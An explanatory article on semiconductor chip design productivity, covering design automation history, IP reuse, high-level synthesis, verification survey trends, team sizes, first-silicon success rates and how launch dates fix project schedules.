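The evidence for the new unit is weaker than the jump in R² suggests. Numetrics defines complexity as the effort a chip requires, and a formula whose weights come from data on effort will correlate with effort. The white paper doesn't say whether the plotted projects were the ones Numetrics used to set the weights. If they were, the R² of 0.52 overstates how well the formula predicts effort. The company also attributed the remaining 48% of the variation to skill, tools, leadership and bad luck. Part of it must be error in the weights, and the data can't separate that error from the other causes. A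 higher R² wouldn't settle the matter either, because if complexity explained all the variation in effort, every team would be equally productive.

Older work suggests that comparisons are more reliable when the chips are alike. *Studies in VLSI technology economics. IV. Models for gate array design productivity* covers 70 designs from five large corporations, none above 25,000 gates. Most were gate arrays, chips on which the factory has already made the transistors and the designer only adds the wiring. The correlation between the model's values and the observed ones was 0.85, an R² of about 0.72. Numetrics, which the consulting firm McKinsey later bought, also advised clients to compare projects of similar application and style, which requires a large database. Its chief executive, Ron Collett, told a conference that the company had benchmarked 1,200 projects from more than 35 companies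 and that reuse had more than doubled in ten years (Design & Reuse, 2007).

Complexity-adjusted measures are better for comparing teams in the same period than for tracking productivity over decades. If Numetrics re-estimates its weights as tools improve, a task that has become easy counts as less complex, and the gain disappears from the productivity figure. If it keeps the old weights, they gradually stop describing the work designers do. The adjusted figures should still grow more slowly than gates per designer-year, because they discount memory and reuse, but how much more slowly depends on weights that outsiders can't see.

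### After 2013

Nothing public replaced the roadmap's model. Kahng, who had long worked on the roadmap's design chapter, and his colleagues wrote in 2016 that measures of what design tools contribute to whole products were "yet to be developed". They considered industry revenue as a rough indicator. But EDA companies had earned just over 2% of semiconductor revenue for two decades, while the Gartner/Dataquest productivity series rose more than a hundredfold, so revenue can hardly track productivity.

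Kahng and colleagues proposed a narrower test, running successive versions of one tool on the same design. They tested four versions of a leading placement and routing tool, released between 2010 and 2015, on three small open-source circuits. On a 45 nm process, the oldest version produced layouts that had 13% more wire and used 9% more power than the newest version's, and it took 31% longer to run. Run time did not fall steadily, since the second-oldest version took 90% longer than the newest. On a 28 nm process, the two oldest versions could not complete one of the circuits and left more than 5,000 violations of the layout rules.

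Anyone with the licences can repeat this method, and because the chip stays the same, a larger design cannot be mistaken for a better tool. However, it measures layout quality and software running time but leaves out the engineers' work. The researchers also cautioned that their test cases were small and far from comprehensive.

The remaining evidence is mostly private or commercial. Design & Reuse's *SoC Silicon and Software Design Cost Analysis* (2013), a notice for an industry study, reported that software had become the largest part of the effort to create a system-on-chip and that the cost of integrating IP blocks was rising.

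## How did designers become so much more productive?

Designers became more productive mostly because they stopped specifying so much of the chip themselves. In the 1970s, engineers and draftsmen chose the shape and position of nearly every transistor. Engineers now reuse existing blocks for most of the logic and write code for the rest, which software turns into transistors. With each change they gave up some control over the circuit, and often some speed, area or power efficiency.

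| Change | What the engineer supplies | What the software or the existing design fills in | What the chip may lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mead-Conway layout rules | The shape of each transistor and wire, in multiples of one length | Scaling to a newer process | Area |
| Schematic capture | A diagram of transistors or gates | The netlist | Very little |
| Standard cells, automatic placement and routing | A netlist of ready-drawn gates | The position of each gate and wire | Density, finely tuned transistors |
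| RTL and logic synthesis | What happens on each clock tick | The choice and size of gates | Speed, power efficiency |
| IP block reuse | The choice of blocks and the connections between them | The inside of each block | A close fit to this particular chip |
| Identical cores | One core and the links between copies | The other copies | Speed on programs that don't divide well |
| High-level synthesis | An algorithm in C-like code | What happens on each clock tick | Area, speed, power efficiency |

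### Drawing every transistor

A layout designer in the late 1970s finished five to ten transistors a day, including checks and corrections, according to Intel's Lattin in *VLSI Design Methodology* (1979). He projected that by 1982 a 100,000-transistor microprocessor would need 60 person-years for layout and another 60 for debugging.

Lattin's remedy was to draw fewer transistors and copy more of them. He measured this by dividing the number of transistors on a chip, leaving out data and program memory, by the number drawn individually. The ratio was about 1.1 for Intel's 8080 processor and 4.4 for the 8086, where designers drew 6,600 of 29,000 transistors. He thought ratios of 10 to 20 were possible and would cut the 60 person-years of layout to five.

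Factory rules also made layout harder. Each process has minimum widths and spacings for the features on each layer, and these changed as the process improved. Lyon (1981), in *Simplified Design Rules for VLSI Layouts*, warned that a process could shrink while a team was still designing a chip for it. In *VLSI design movement* (2024), Lynn Conway describes the simpler method she developed with Carver Mead. In early 1977 she looked for the simplest possible set of rules and based it on a single length, the largest of all the minimum widths, separations, extensions and overlaps in a process. Designers could then draw everything in multiples of that length and rescale the whole drawing by changing its value.

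This wasted some area. If one layer needs features 4 µm wide and the others need only 3 µm, the simplest version of the rule makes them all 4 µm. But the method made layout much easier to teach. Students used it to design chips in university courses, and *The MPC Adventures* (1981), a Xerox report on those courses, says industry adopted it within a few years.

### Schematics, cells and synthesis at Intel

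The number of transistors in Intel's processors grew about fourfold with each major new architecture. In *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2016) write that hiring could not have kept up with that growth and that new tools made up the difference. They helped build those tools, so they have a reason to rate them highly, but they specify which parts of each chip the tools handled.

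For the 80286 of 1982, engineers wrote an RTL model, translated it by hand into gates and transistors, and entered the result into a schematic capture system, which produced a netlist. They could simulate the netlist and compare it with the RTL. They still had to make every change in both the RTL and the schematic, and they did the layout by hand.

Standard gates would have saved more work, but Intel tried to simulate the 8086 with them in the mid-1970s and failed. Engineers then worked in NMOS, an older transistor technology, and packed circuits tightly using tricks that no standard gate could represent. Intel moved to CMOS for the 80386 of 1985. Such tricks gained much less in CMOS, so designers could give them up with little loss and use a library of standard cells. A program called TimberWolf placed the cells by simulated annealing. It tried random moves and kept those that improved the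 layout. Early in the run, it also kept some that made the layout worse, to avoid settling too soon. Other programs added the wiring.

For the 80486 of 1989, Intel automated the whole path from RTL to layout for the control logic. Engineers still drew the datapath, the circuits that do the arithmetic, by hand to make it fast and dense. About 100 people designed the chip. Its 8-kilobyte cache took little design effort for its size. At six transistors per bit, the cache accounts for about 390,000 of the chip's 1.2 million transistors.

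People were sometimes a bigger obstacle than the software. Every project group at Intel wanted its own cells, so working on the common library was one of the most political assignments in the company. On the Pentium, layout designers had a new editor that worked with symbols for transistors and wires, but they kept drawing individual shapes. After they received basic training and a few more tools, their productivity tripled within weeks.

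Each new level of description also added a translation to check. On the Pentium, Intel replaced simulation of the datapath schematics with software that proved them equivalent to the RTL, so engineers no longer had to write tests for that step. They still had to check that the RTL itself did what they intended, and the tools automated this much less successfully than translation. Gelsinger and colleagues put RTL simulation at more than 80% of the computing resources, which helps explain why verification now takes more labour than any other step.

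### One adder at several levels

Eriksson, Henriksson and colleagues (2002), in *Full-Custom vs. Standard-Cell Design Flow*, designed two kinds of 64-bit adder both by hand and with tools, on the same 0.35 µm process. The first, a ripple-carry adder, works like addition on paper, with each of 64 cells passing a carry to the next. The second, a Han-Carlson adder, computes the carries in a tree, which is much faster but needs more wiring.

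A 64-bit ripple-carry adder drawn by hand has 16 transistors per cell, plus a two-transistor inverter in every second cell, for a total of about 1,090. Drawing them one at a time at Lattin's rate of ten a day would take 109 working days. A designer who draws two neighbouring cells and copies the pair 32 times has to draw only 34 transistors, which takes three to four days. With standard cells, the designer writes a netlist of 64 full-adder cells and draws no transistors. In RTL, the designer writes a plus sign, and the synthesis tool selects the type of adder.

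| Adder | Description supplied | Delay | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ripple-carry, by hand | Drawn transistors | 31.5 ns | 0.011 mm² |
| Ripple-carry, automatic layout | Netlist of cells | 30.3 ns | 0.045 mm² |
| Han-Carlson, by hand, fastest circuits | Drawn transistors | 1.2 ns | 0.618 mm² |
| Han-Carlson, by hand, ordinary circuits | Drawn transistors | 2.1 ns | 0.416 mm² |
| Han-Carlson, optimised by synthesis | Netlist of cells | 2.6 ns | 0.212 mm² |
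| Tool's choice | Plus sign | 3.3 ns | 0.270 mm² |

For the ripple-carry adder, automatic layout took four times the area of a hand layout at about the same speed. For the Han-Carlson adder, the best hand design was 2.2 times as fast as the synthesised one but took almost three times the area. Most of that speed advantage came from domino logic, a fast circuit style that the cell library didn't offer. With ordinary circuits, the hand design was only 18% faster and took twice the area. Eriksson and colleagues concluded that the software placed and routed the Han-Carlson adder about as well as a person. They expected it to do better than a person on adders wider than 64 bits, because the critical wires lengthen in proportion to the adder's width in a hand layout but only with the square root of the width in an automatic one.

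The adder the tool chose for the plus sign was also 28% slower than the one it made from a Han-Carlson netlist, so an engineer who knew about adders could still improve the result.

Eriksson and colleagues roughly estimated afterwards that the Han-Carlson adder took about 24 hours to design by hand and six with the tools, and that the ripple-carry adder took four hours by hand and two with the tools. The adders' delays come from simulation and timing analysis, not from measurements of finished chips.

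### What automation costs on whole chips

*High Performance and Low Power Design Techniques for ASIC and Custom*, a set of slides by Chinnery, estimates that engineers were about 16 times as productive with an automated flow as with full custom design, and four times as productive as with a mixture of the two. The automated designs were slower, though the gap narrowed. *Achieving 550 MHz in an ASIC Methodology*, a 2001 paper by Chinnery, Nikolić and Keutzer, reports that a good automated design was typically two to five times slower than a handcrafted one. Chinnery's slides put that earlier gap at three to eight times and estimate that it had fallen below two by 2013. Custom chips had also done 2.6 to 7 times as much work per unit of energy.

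The size of the speed gap depended heavily on how well a team used its tools. Chinnery estimated that a typical automated design lost a factor of 2.1 in speed through its microarchitecture, the way a design divides its work among clock ticks, and that an excellent one lost nothing. A team willing to put in more engineering time could therefore recover some of the speed that seemed lost to automation.

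Automation can even produce a better chip than custom design. Toshiba redesigned a processor core that had originally been mostly full custom, using synthesis on blocks 10 to 100 times larger than the custom ones. Compared with a custom version on the same 65 nm process, the synthesised core was 12.5% faster and 30% smaller, and Chinnery puts the team's productivity at four times that of custom design. The layout was square instead of tall, which shortened the wires by 30%. Chinnery chose this case as a great example, so it is probably near the best that automation could do at the time. But he noted that custom teams rarely have enough engineers to use all the techniques available to them. A tool that produces a slightly worse circuit can therefore lead to a better chip if the engineers use the time it saves to improve the chip's overall organisation.

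By 2013, most designs that their makers called custom used automated methods except for memory and the datapaths that limited their speed.

### Why reuse counts for so much

Synthesis and automatic layout shorten particular steps, but designers still have to specify, write and verify every new function. Reusing a block avoids most of that work. *Design Automation Technology Roadmap*, a handbook chapter, distinguishes three kinds of block by how finished they are and explains the limits of each. A soft block is RTL or similar code, which a team can take to any factory but still has to lay out. A firm block has been partitioned and floorplanned down to the level of cells, and can still move to another process. A hard block comes with its layout complete, which saves the most work but ties the customer to one manufacturing process.

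How much a team gains depends on the share of gates that it reuses, *r*, and on the effort that a reused gate takes relative to a new one, *s*:

productivity multiple = 1 ÷ (1 − *r* + *r* × *s*)

If a team reuses 75% of its gates and a reused gate takes a tenth of the effort of a new one, productivity rises about threefold. If a reused gate takes half the effort, as the Japanese roadmap group assumed, productivity rises only 1.6 times.

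By this formula, the roadmap's largest single step, the 340% gain from reusing small blocks (2,500 to 74,999 gates) in 1997, is hard to accept as an industry average. Even if reused gates took no effort, a team would have to reuse 77% of its gates to gain that much. The 1997 roadmap put reuse in systems-on-chip at 40% that year, and effortless reuse at that level would multiply productivity by only 1.7. The 340% may apply to a design made almost entirely of existing blocks, or it may include other improvements made at the same time. Either way, the average engineer probably gained much less in 1997 and the rest later, as reuse spread.

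Reuse also has drawbacks that the productivity figures don't include. The original designers must make a block general enough for unknown customers, with enough margin in timing, power and noise to work in many different chips. They also have to document it, and the customer has to find a block that fits. A chip made from such blocks includes functions and margins that it doesn't need.

A rough industry estimate also puts reuse on a par with the big changes in tools. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing The Next Level Of Productivity* reports a keynote in which Anirudh Devgan, chief executive of the EDA company Cadence, credited transistor-level design, cell-based design and reuse with about a tenfold gain each. These are round numbers rather than measurements, and Devgan's company sells design tools.

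### Copied cores and memory

Copying a block within a chip saves even more work than reusing one from elsewhere, because the team has only one block to understand. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors credited identical cores with its 2009 doubling of productivity. The chip gives up speed on any program that programmers can't divide into parallel parts. Some of the work also moves from hardware engineers to programmers, and the roadmap's 2009 edition put software at 80% or more of development cost for some embedded systems.

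Memory is the extreme case of copying, because a program called a memory compiler generates it. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), a companion to the roadmap's design chapter, models how memory would fill the chip if productivity lagged. In the model, a team has ten person-years to fill one square centimetre of silicon. In 2001 that was enough for a wide range of mixtures, such as 20% memory, 18% new logic and 62% reused logic. But the number of available transistors doubles with each process node, while productivity in the model grows only 42%. By 2016 the same team can fill the chip only if about 95% of it is memory. Designers would keep the freedom they had in 2001 only if productivity doubled at every node.

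This was a projection of what would happen if tools improved too slowly. A large memory on a real chip doesn't prove that the projection came true, because customers may want a large cache for speed, and memory uses less power than logic. The same chapter assumes that 10% of logic but only 0.4% of memory switches at any time, and calculates that a 0.1-watt limit alone would make a handheld chip almost entirely memory by 2016.

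### High-level synthesis

High-level synthesis (HLS) starts from an algorithm, usually written in C++ or the related language SystemC, and the tool works out the tick-by-tick timing. HLS saves nothing on the 64-bit adder, because RTL already describes the addition with a plus sign. It helps when the chip has to add up, say, 64 numbers. In RTL the engineer must choose between one adder used for 64 ticks and 63 adders that finish much sooner, then write the registers and control logic for that choice. In C++ the engineer writes a short loop, and the HLS tool chooses the number of adders to suit the speed and area targets and generates the rest.

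The same high-level synthesis (HLS) code can serve several products. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of High-Level Synthesis* quotes a practitioner who wants one algorithm for both a mobile phone and a base station, at different levels of performance. In RTL these could be two separate designs. *What's The Real Benefit Of High-Level Synthesis?*, also in Semiconductor Engineering, describes productivity as the reason new users try HLS and this kind of reuse as the reason they stay.

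The best evidence on how high-level synthesis (HLS) compares with handwritten register-transfer level (RTL) code is *Are We There Yet?*, a survey by Lahti, Sjövall and colleagues of the literature since 2010. It covers 46 papers and 118 applications. On average the RTL produced better circuits, but development with HLS took about a third of the time, and designers were more than four times as productive. The papers are case studies, many of them small compared with a commercial chip, and an engineer who builds the same circuit twice learns from the first attempt. Cadence, which sells an HLS tool, found similar gains in an anonymous industry survey. *2019 Annual HLS Survey Results* (dpursley, 2019), on the company's blog, reports that current users rated HLS over 2.5 times as productive as handwritten RTL for design and nearly four times as productive for verification. These ratings leave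 out people who tried HLS and gave up.

HLS has not displaced RTL despite the threefold saving in time, though developers of HLS tools once expected it to. *Ghosts of HLS past, present and future*, a practitioner's blog post, counts three generations of tools, from academic projects in the 1980s through commercial tools for custom chips in the 1990s to the current ones. In the Semiconductor Engineering discussion, a tool developer named Dart recalled the early assumption that productivity would matter most and circuit quality was secondary. "We were wrong," he said. Tambe, Brooks and Wei (2022), in *Learnings from a HLS-based High-Productivity Digital VLSI Flow*, found adoption growing but still named quality as a main obstacle.

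Quality matters so much because a company pays for design once but for silicon on every chip. If HLS saves $2 million of engineering on a block but makes the block larger, adding five cents to the cost of each chip, the company loses money once it sells more than 40 million chips. Logic synthesis faced the same objection in the 1980s, but its quality losses shrank as the tools improved, and it took over decisions about individual gates that engineers could safely leave to software. HLS takes over decisions about what happens on each clock tick, which largely determine how fast a processor is. That is probably why Gelsinger and colleagues wrote that no synthesis above RTL had emerged in processor design, although engineers do use higher-level models to plan and check processors.

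There are also more practical obstacles. Pierre Paulin of the EDA company Synopsys pointed to the lack of a standard language and programming model. Lahti and colleagues note that getting the best results still takes hardware expertise, so a company can't just hand the work to programmers. And because most of the RTL in a typical system-on-chip is reused, writing new logic faster can save only part of the labour.

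High-level synthesis (HLS) has done best on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that the user configures after manufacture. On a 90 nm process, circuits on an FPGA took 18 to 35 times the area of standard-cell versions and ran at about a third of the speed. FPGA users have already accepted that loss, so a somewhat less efficient design matters less to them. They also don't pay for masks, and they can correct a mistake by reconfiguring the chip. Among custom chips, HLS suits blocks that carry out a well-defined calculation on a stream of data, such as video processing or machine learning, especially when a company expects to build the same algorithm again at a different speed.

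## Did chip projects get shorter?

High-level synthesis cuts the time needed to develop a block, just as logic synthesis and automatic layout earlier cut the time for other steps. But whole projects get shorter only if chips grow more slowly than productivity, and the industry's planners expected growth in chip size to use up nearly all of the productivity gain.

### The targets of 2001

In 2001 the ITRS design working group set out what system-on-chip design teams would have to achieve by 2016. Output per designer-year had to rise from 1.2 million logic transistors to 117.3 million, and the design cycle had to fall from 12 months to 9. The last column of the table multiplies output by the cycle length and by an assumed team of ten engineers.

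| Year | Logic transistors per designer-year | Design cycle | Chip that ten engineers can design in one cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 1.2 million | 12 months | 12 million |
| 2004 | 2.6 million | 12 months | 26 million |
| 2007 | 5.9 million | 11 months | 54 million |
| 2010 | 13.5 million | 11 months | 124 million |
| 2013 | 37.4 million | 10 months | 312 million |
| 2016 | 117.3 million | 9 months | 880 million |

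Output per designer rises 98-fold and the chip grows 73-fold, so the schedule can shorten by a factor of only 1.3. At the 2016 output per designer, ten people could have designed the 2001 chip in less than four days. The 17% cut by 2013 was also far less ambitious than the 1997 roadmap's target of 55% by 2012.

### The surveys and who pays for them

The longest public record of actual projects is a series of surveys. Collett International Research ran the first two, in 2002 and 2004, according to Siemens' *Does Design Size Influence First Silicon Success?*. Mentor Graphics, an EDA company that is now part of Siemens, revived the series in 2007, and Wilson Research Group has run it since 2010. Siemens commissions the survey, which it calls vendor-independent. It also designs the questions and analyses the answers, according to its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024). Siemens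 sells verification tools, so it has a commercial interest in findings that make verification look hard.

Survey participants report how many engineers their project had at its peak, whether it finished behind its original schedule, and how many times the company had the chip made before it was ready for production. The survey samples people, so a project with 300 engineers is more likely to appear than one with ten, and several colleagues may describe the same chip.

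The samples have also changed. Foster (2017) reported in *Trends in Functional Verification* that the 2016 survey had 1,738 participants. His comparisons with earlier years imply about 530 in 2012 and 185 in Collett's 2004 survey. Foster, who is chief verification scientist at Siemens EDA and writes up the results, acknowledged in Siemens' *Epilogue* to the 2012 survey that people from a single list, who worked on more advanced projects, had dominated the 2010 sample. He also accepted the criticism that the survey pools all markets, from military equipment to mobile phones, which makes it hard for a company to compare itself with the results.

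A bigger break in the survey results came in 2024. Until 2022, Wilson recruited respondents from industry lists, including the membership of Siemens' own training site. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says the survey switched to a commercial sample provider in 2024 and warns against treating results from before and after the switch as equivalent. The 2024 report still describes a sample from industry lists, so it is unclear exactly what changed that year.

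| Survey | Participants | Custom-chip projects behind schedule | First-silicon success | Share of project time spent on verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | about 530 | 67% | about 30% | 56% |
| 2014 | 1,886 | 61% | about 30% | 56% |
| 2016 | 1,738 | 69% | about 30% | 55% |
| 2022 | – | – | 24% | – |
| 2024 | 597 | 75% | 14% | – |
| 2026 | 604, of whom 320 on custom chips | most | 5% | 49% |

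The 30% is Foster's rounded figure for the years before 2022. He gave it and the 24% in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*.

### Lateness and respins

About two-thirds of projects finished late between 2012 and 2016, with no clear trend, and by 2024 the share had risen to three-quarters. These figures don't show whether projects got shorter, because lateness is measured against each project's plan. If every company halved both its planned and actual times, the share of late projects would stay the same.

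Shorter plans can also cause delays. For *I created the Verification Gap*, Narayan and Symons of Oracle Labs interviewed designers, verification engineers, managers and tool vendors about why verification falls behind. They stress that their sample was not scientific. Many interviewees said that aggressive milestones made teams skip documentation, code reviews and checks inside the RTL. When problems appeared, engineers then lost time working out how the design worked. So a rise in lateness could mean that projects were taking longer or that managers were setting shorter schedules.

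First-silicon success fell further and faster than on-time completion. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes that the success rate had been fairly stable for most of 20 years while designs grew, which suggests that verification was keeping up. The fall from 14% to 5% between 2024 and 2026 is too large to be sampling error. Siemens found that the 2024 decline was especially pronounced among system companies, such as carmakers and cloud providers, that used to buy their chips and now design them. The average may have fallen partly because less experienced companies joined the industry, but Siemens doesn't claim to have established the cause.

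Respins lengthen generation time even if design time stays the same. If 95% of projects need at least one respin instead of 70%, and each respin takes 8 to 12 weeks in the factory, the average project reaches production at least two to three weeks later. The true delay is probably longer, because this estimate counts at most one respin per project and leaves out the time needed to find and fix the fault.

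But companies also use respins to save time. McKinsey's *IC Project planning with strict TTM window* describes a company that was going to miss its customers' deadlines by more than six months and had no spare engineers. It planned two tapeouts instead of trying to get the chip right at the first. The first chip had only the features needed to prove the concept and the technology, and the second added the rest. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. Such projects would count as first-silicon failures in the survey, even if they went to plan.

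### Who absorbed the work

*Effort behind reusing IP blocks is underestimated* (Design & Reuse, 2007) reports a talk by Ron Collett of Numetrics, whose benchmarks showed that the average team doubled in size between 2000 and 2006, or about 12% a year. Collett also said that more reuse tended to mean less effort, shorter cycle times and fewer respins. He was comparing projects with each other, so average schedules could still have stayed the same if the projects with more reuse were also less ambitious.

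The Wilson surveys found slower growth after that. *Part 8* of Siemens' 2022 results reports that the number of verification engineers grew more than twice as fast as the number of designers from 2007 and had roughly caught up by 2022, which implies there were about six verification engineers for every ten designers in 2007. The whole team nearly doubled in those 15 years, growing 4.2% a year, and almost two-thirds of the added engineers worked on verification.

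These are averages, and the typical project is smaller than the famous ones. In 2016 the average project had no more than a dozen design engineers and a dozen verification engineers at its peak. Processor teams are larger and have a much higher proportion of verification engineers. The ITRS working group counted two verification engineers per designer on these teams in 2001, and the ratio has since risen to about five on some projects.

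Designers also spend about half their time on verification, so a team with equal numbers of designers and verification engineers devotes about three-quarters of its labour to it, slightly more than Wong and colleagues' upper figure of 70%. Yet the share of project time spent on verification barely changed between 2012 and 2016, and in 2026 Siemens put it at 49%. Companies appear to have handled the extra verification work by having more people do it in parallel, which kept schedules from getting longer but raised costs.

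### Foster's argument that the gap never happened

Foster used the 2012 survey to argue that the industry had escaped the crisis forecast in the 1990s. In his 2013 talk, he said the industry "never felt the effects" of the difference in growth rates. In 2017 he said automation and reuse had closed the gap.

His 2017 slides support this with a chart of the transistors that factories produced and the total number of electronic engineers. The chart's title says that design productivity had grown by five orders of magnitude since 1985. But the chart counts every copy of every chip, so making twice as many copies of the same phone processor raises the number of transistors per engineer without any new design work. Memory chips inflate the count further, and many electronic engineers don't design chips.

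Team sizes support his argument better. The 1997 roadmap projected that the number of designers a chip needed would rise 30% a year, or 51-fold over 15 years. If transistor counts grew at their long-run rate of roughly 37% a year and productivity grew 20% a year, the increase would be about sevenfold. The average team grew less than twofold between 2007 and 2022, so at least the average project avoided the headcount crisis that the 1997 group feared.

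But the average project may not have grown as fast as the largest chips. Siemens EDA found that 31% of projects had more than 80 million gates, not counting memory, in both 2014 and 2016, while the share with more than 500 million rose from 17% to 20%. If all chips had grown 37% a year, they would have nearly doubled in size over those two years, and the share above 80 million gates should have risen noticeably. Chips became more complex in other ways. The share of projects with at least one processor on the chip was 52% in 2004, 71% in 2012 and 97% in 2026, though the last figure comes from the new sample.

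Others who had followed the industry for years disagreed with Foster. Collett (2010) wrote in *The rise and fall of productivity* that productivity was rising in absolute terms but falling relative to the complexity of designs, and that teams kept getting larger. Foster himself had drawn a productivity gap a few years before his talk. In the slides for *If this stuff is so great, then why isn't everybody doing it?*, he assumed for illustration that the number of transistors a factory can make grows 58% a year, the amount of logic engineers can design grows 41%, and the amount they can verify grows 25%. At those rates, design capacity would double relative to verification capacity about every six years.

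In his 2013 talk, he raised the same concern about verification. He argued that verification effort grows at a "double exponential rate", so the methods that had closed the design gap would not be enough to close the next one. A circuit with *n* bits of storage has up to 2ⁿ states, so if *n* grows exponentially, the number of states grows as an exponential of an exponential. But no team tries to check every state, and the surveys don't fit his claim, since the number of verification engineers grew at an ordinary exponential rate of only 6.2% a year. Narayan and Symons found that the evidence for a verification gap depended on the measure, because the number of verification engineers per designer was rising but the number of respins was not.

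That was before first-silicon success fell. Foster, the best-known sceptic of the first productivity gap, now cites that fall and the rise in late projects as evidence of a second, which he calls "Productivity Gap 2.0". He told Semiconductor Engineering that productivity had to increase significantly.

### Evidence that projects did get shorter

Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity* drew a very different conclusion from the 2020 survey, which had 1,492 participants, about half of them working on custom chips. It reported that designs had become larger and more complex, yet design time had shortened and team sizes had stayed essentially flat.

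The article's two charts plot the peak number of engineers and how projects' completion dates compared with their original schedules. Neither shows project length in months, so the claim about design time presumably rests on other survey answers or on the engineers the magazine interviewed. The article also says that productivity had approximately matched the growth in complexity since 2016. If teams stay the same size, design time falls only when productivity grows faster than complexity, so the two claims are consistent only if the reduction was small.

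Still, the engineers in the article gave good reasons why projects might have become shorter. Joe Mallett of Synopsys estimated that a chip had perhaps 20 IP blocks ten years earlier, about half of them reused, and 60 by 2020, about 70% of them reused. The number of new blocks therefore rose only from about 10 to 18. Benoit de Lescure of Arteris IP, which sells on-chip connections between blocks, said that teams could now divide a chip into pieces and fix the timing of all of them in parallel on rented computers. Teams once had to do much of this work in sequence, so the change saves calendar time directly.

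Flat team sizes are also consistent with the longer series if most of the growth since 2007 came before 2016. But an average can hide differences between projects. Jeremiah Cessna of Cadence thought headcounts were probably steady for block-level work but rising for leading-edge systems-on-chip, where there was more to do.

The best evidence on project length comes from a database that is not public. McKinsey's *Improving semiconductor R&D* covers more than 2,000 chip projects. McKinsey found that companies often drastically underestimated the staff they needed and had to catch up later, and judged that about 80% of projects could use better planning. McKinsey also sells such planning, and its *Numetrics by the numbers* advertises software that forecasts staffing and schedules from the same kind of data.

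One company used these forecasts on 80 of its 209 projects. Over five years its projects came to finish close to schedule, and projects of similar complexity took up to 10% less time when managers used the forecasts. Because this comparison holds complexity fixed, it is better evidence about project length than the Wilson surveys. But the 10% is a maximum from a single company, and the 80 projects may have differed from the rest in other ways. The saving also came from better staffing decisions, not a new design tool.

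The company also took on harder chips. The only projects that scored above about 3.5 on McKinsey's complexity scale were ones with forecasts. The company finished comparable projects faster, but it used its better planning partly to attempt designs it had not tried before.

### More chips per company

Engineers can also use a productivity gain to design more chips. Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that companies that used to make one chip every 18 months were now making four or five a year. He had seen the change in the 12 to 18 months before the interview, even among companies outside consumer electronics, such as makers of chips for test equipment. He attributed the change to chips becoming more specialised.

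Going from one chip in 18 months to four or five a year is a six- to sevenfold increase, more than the four- or fivefold increase Graham mentions elsewhere in the interview. By either figure, the number of chips per company rose far faster than team sizes ever did in the survey, and Graham said nobody was hiring in proportion.

A company can finish more chips per year without shortening its projects. The number of projects under way equals the number finished per year times the average project length in years. A company that still takes 18 months per chip and finishes 4.5 a year must have about seven projects running at any time. With the same staff as before, each project would get about a seventh of the engineers. This could work if most of the chips were variants of one design, or if engineers moved between projects as each reached a new stage. If the company still runs one project at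 a time, each must take less than three months. The company probably runs many overlapping projects that are somewhat smaller and shorter than the old ones.

Part of the increase may also come from how companies divide their products. Designers increasingly build a processor from several dies in one package, and a product with four different dies needs four tapeouts. Graham is also only one executive describing his customers, and his company sells design tools. But his account deserves weight, because a company designing seven chips with the same staff is getting much more from its engineers even if no project is shorter. It might also help explain the fall in first-silicon success, as the same verification engineers would be covering several times as many tapeouts.

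### Dividing up the gain

The average design team nearly doubled in size between 2007 and 2022, so none of the productivity gain went into smaller teams, and the added engineers made still larger designs possible. No public series gives design time in months, but the table shows how much of the gain could have gone into shorter schedules over 15 years. It uses the two growth rates from the Gartner/Dataquest series, about 35% a year with the gains from reuse and copying and about 12% without them. The shares are logarithmic, so a doubling of productivity counts the same whether it halves design time or doubles design size.

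| Change in design time over 15 years | Share of the gain, counting reused and copied gates | Share of the gain, leaving them out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% |
| A quarter shorter | 6% | 17% |
| Half as long | 15% | 41% |

If reused gates are included, most of the productivity gain must have gone into bigger chips, even if every schedule had halved. Without them, halving schedules would have used two-fifths of the gain, and the claim that nearly all of it went into size would be wrong. Schedules seem unlikely to have shortened by more than a quarter, because the public evidence is only a general statement about 2020 and a reduction of at most 10% at one company. Shorter schedules would then account for less than a fifth of the gain, even with reused gates left out. This estimate rests on thin evidence, and respins may since have cancelled some of the time saved for the customer.

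The share that went into more designs is harder to estimate. Graham's account covers a recent period, mostly after the team-size series ends, and there seems to be no public count of tapeouts per company over time. The effort that went into speed and power efficiency is also missing. Stephane Leclerc of Cadence described to Semiconductor Engineering a case in which a stricter design method raised productivity by 30 to 40%. Layouts were ready sooner, but designers used the time saved to improve performance, so a survey of schedules would have found no change.

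McKinsey's database could probably settle much of this, because forecasting schedules requires data on how long past projects took and how many people worked on them. But the database is part of a commercial product, and McKinsey has published little from it beyond figures that help sell the product.

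## What fixes the length of a chip project?

People choose some of the dates in a chip project, such as the launch of a phone, and could choose different ones. Better design tools don't move these dates by themselves, because a team with a fixed launch date has little reason to finish early. They also don't shorten the months it takes to make, package and test a chip.

### Launch dates and the cost of missing them

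Apple releases new iPhones every September, so each new processor has a deadline before its design begins. A games console has to reach the shops before Christmas, or its maker loses the best sales weeks of the year. The date for a server chip depends on when the buyer's data centre is ready, because the chip earns the buyer nothing until then. C.C. Wei, who runs the contract chipmaker TSMC, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that his company checks on the buildings and racks of AI data centres so that its chips don't end up in storage.

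A common textbook model estimates what a delay costs. It assumes that sales in a market rise steadily to a peak halfway through the product's life and then fall steadily to zero. A late product starts from zero, climbs at the same rate and peaks on the same date, but at a lower level. If *d* is the delay divided by the time from the market's start to its peak, then

share of revenue lost = *d* × (3 − *d*) ÷ 2

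For a chip with a two-year market that peaks after 12 months, a three-month delay costs 34% of the revenue and a six-month delay costs 62.5%. These figures assume that revenue rises and falls in straight lines, and a chip whose buyers have no alternative would lose much less.

A late chip also loses ground because competitors keep improving theirs. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition* suggested, as a deliberately simple example, that a week of design time is worth about 1% of performance. At that rate, a chip that arrives six months late has to be about 30% faster than planned to hold the same market position. Similarly, a team that spends another month improving its chip has to gain more than 4% in performance to come out ahead.

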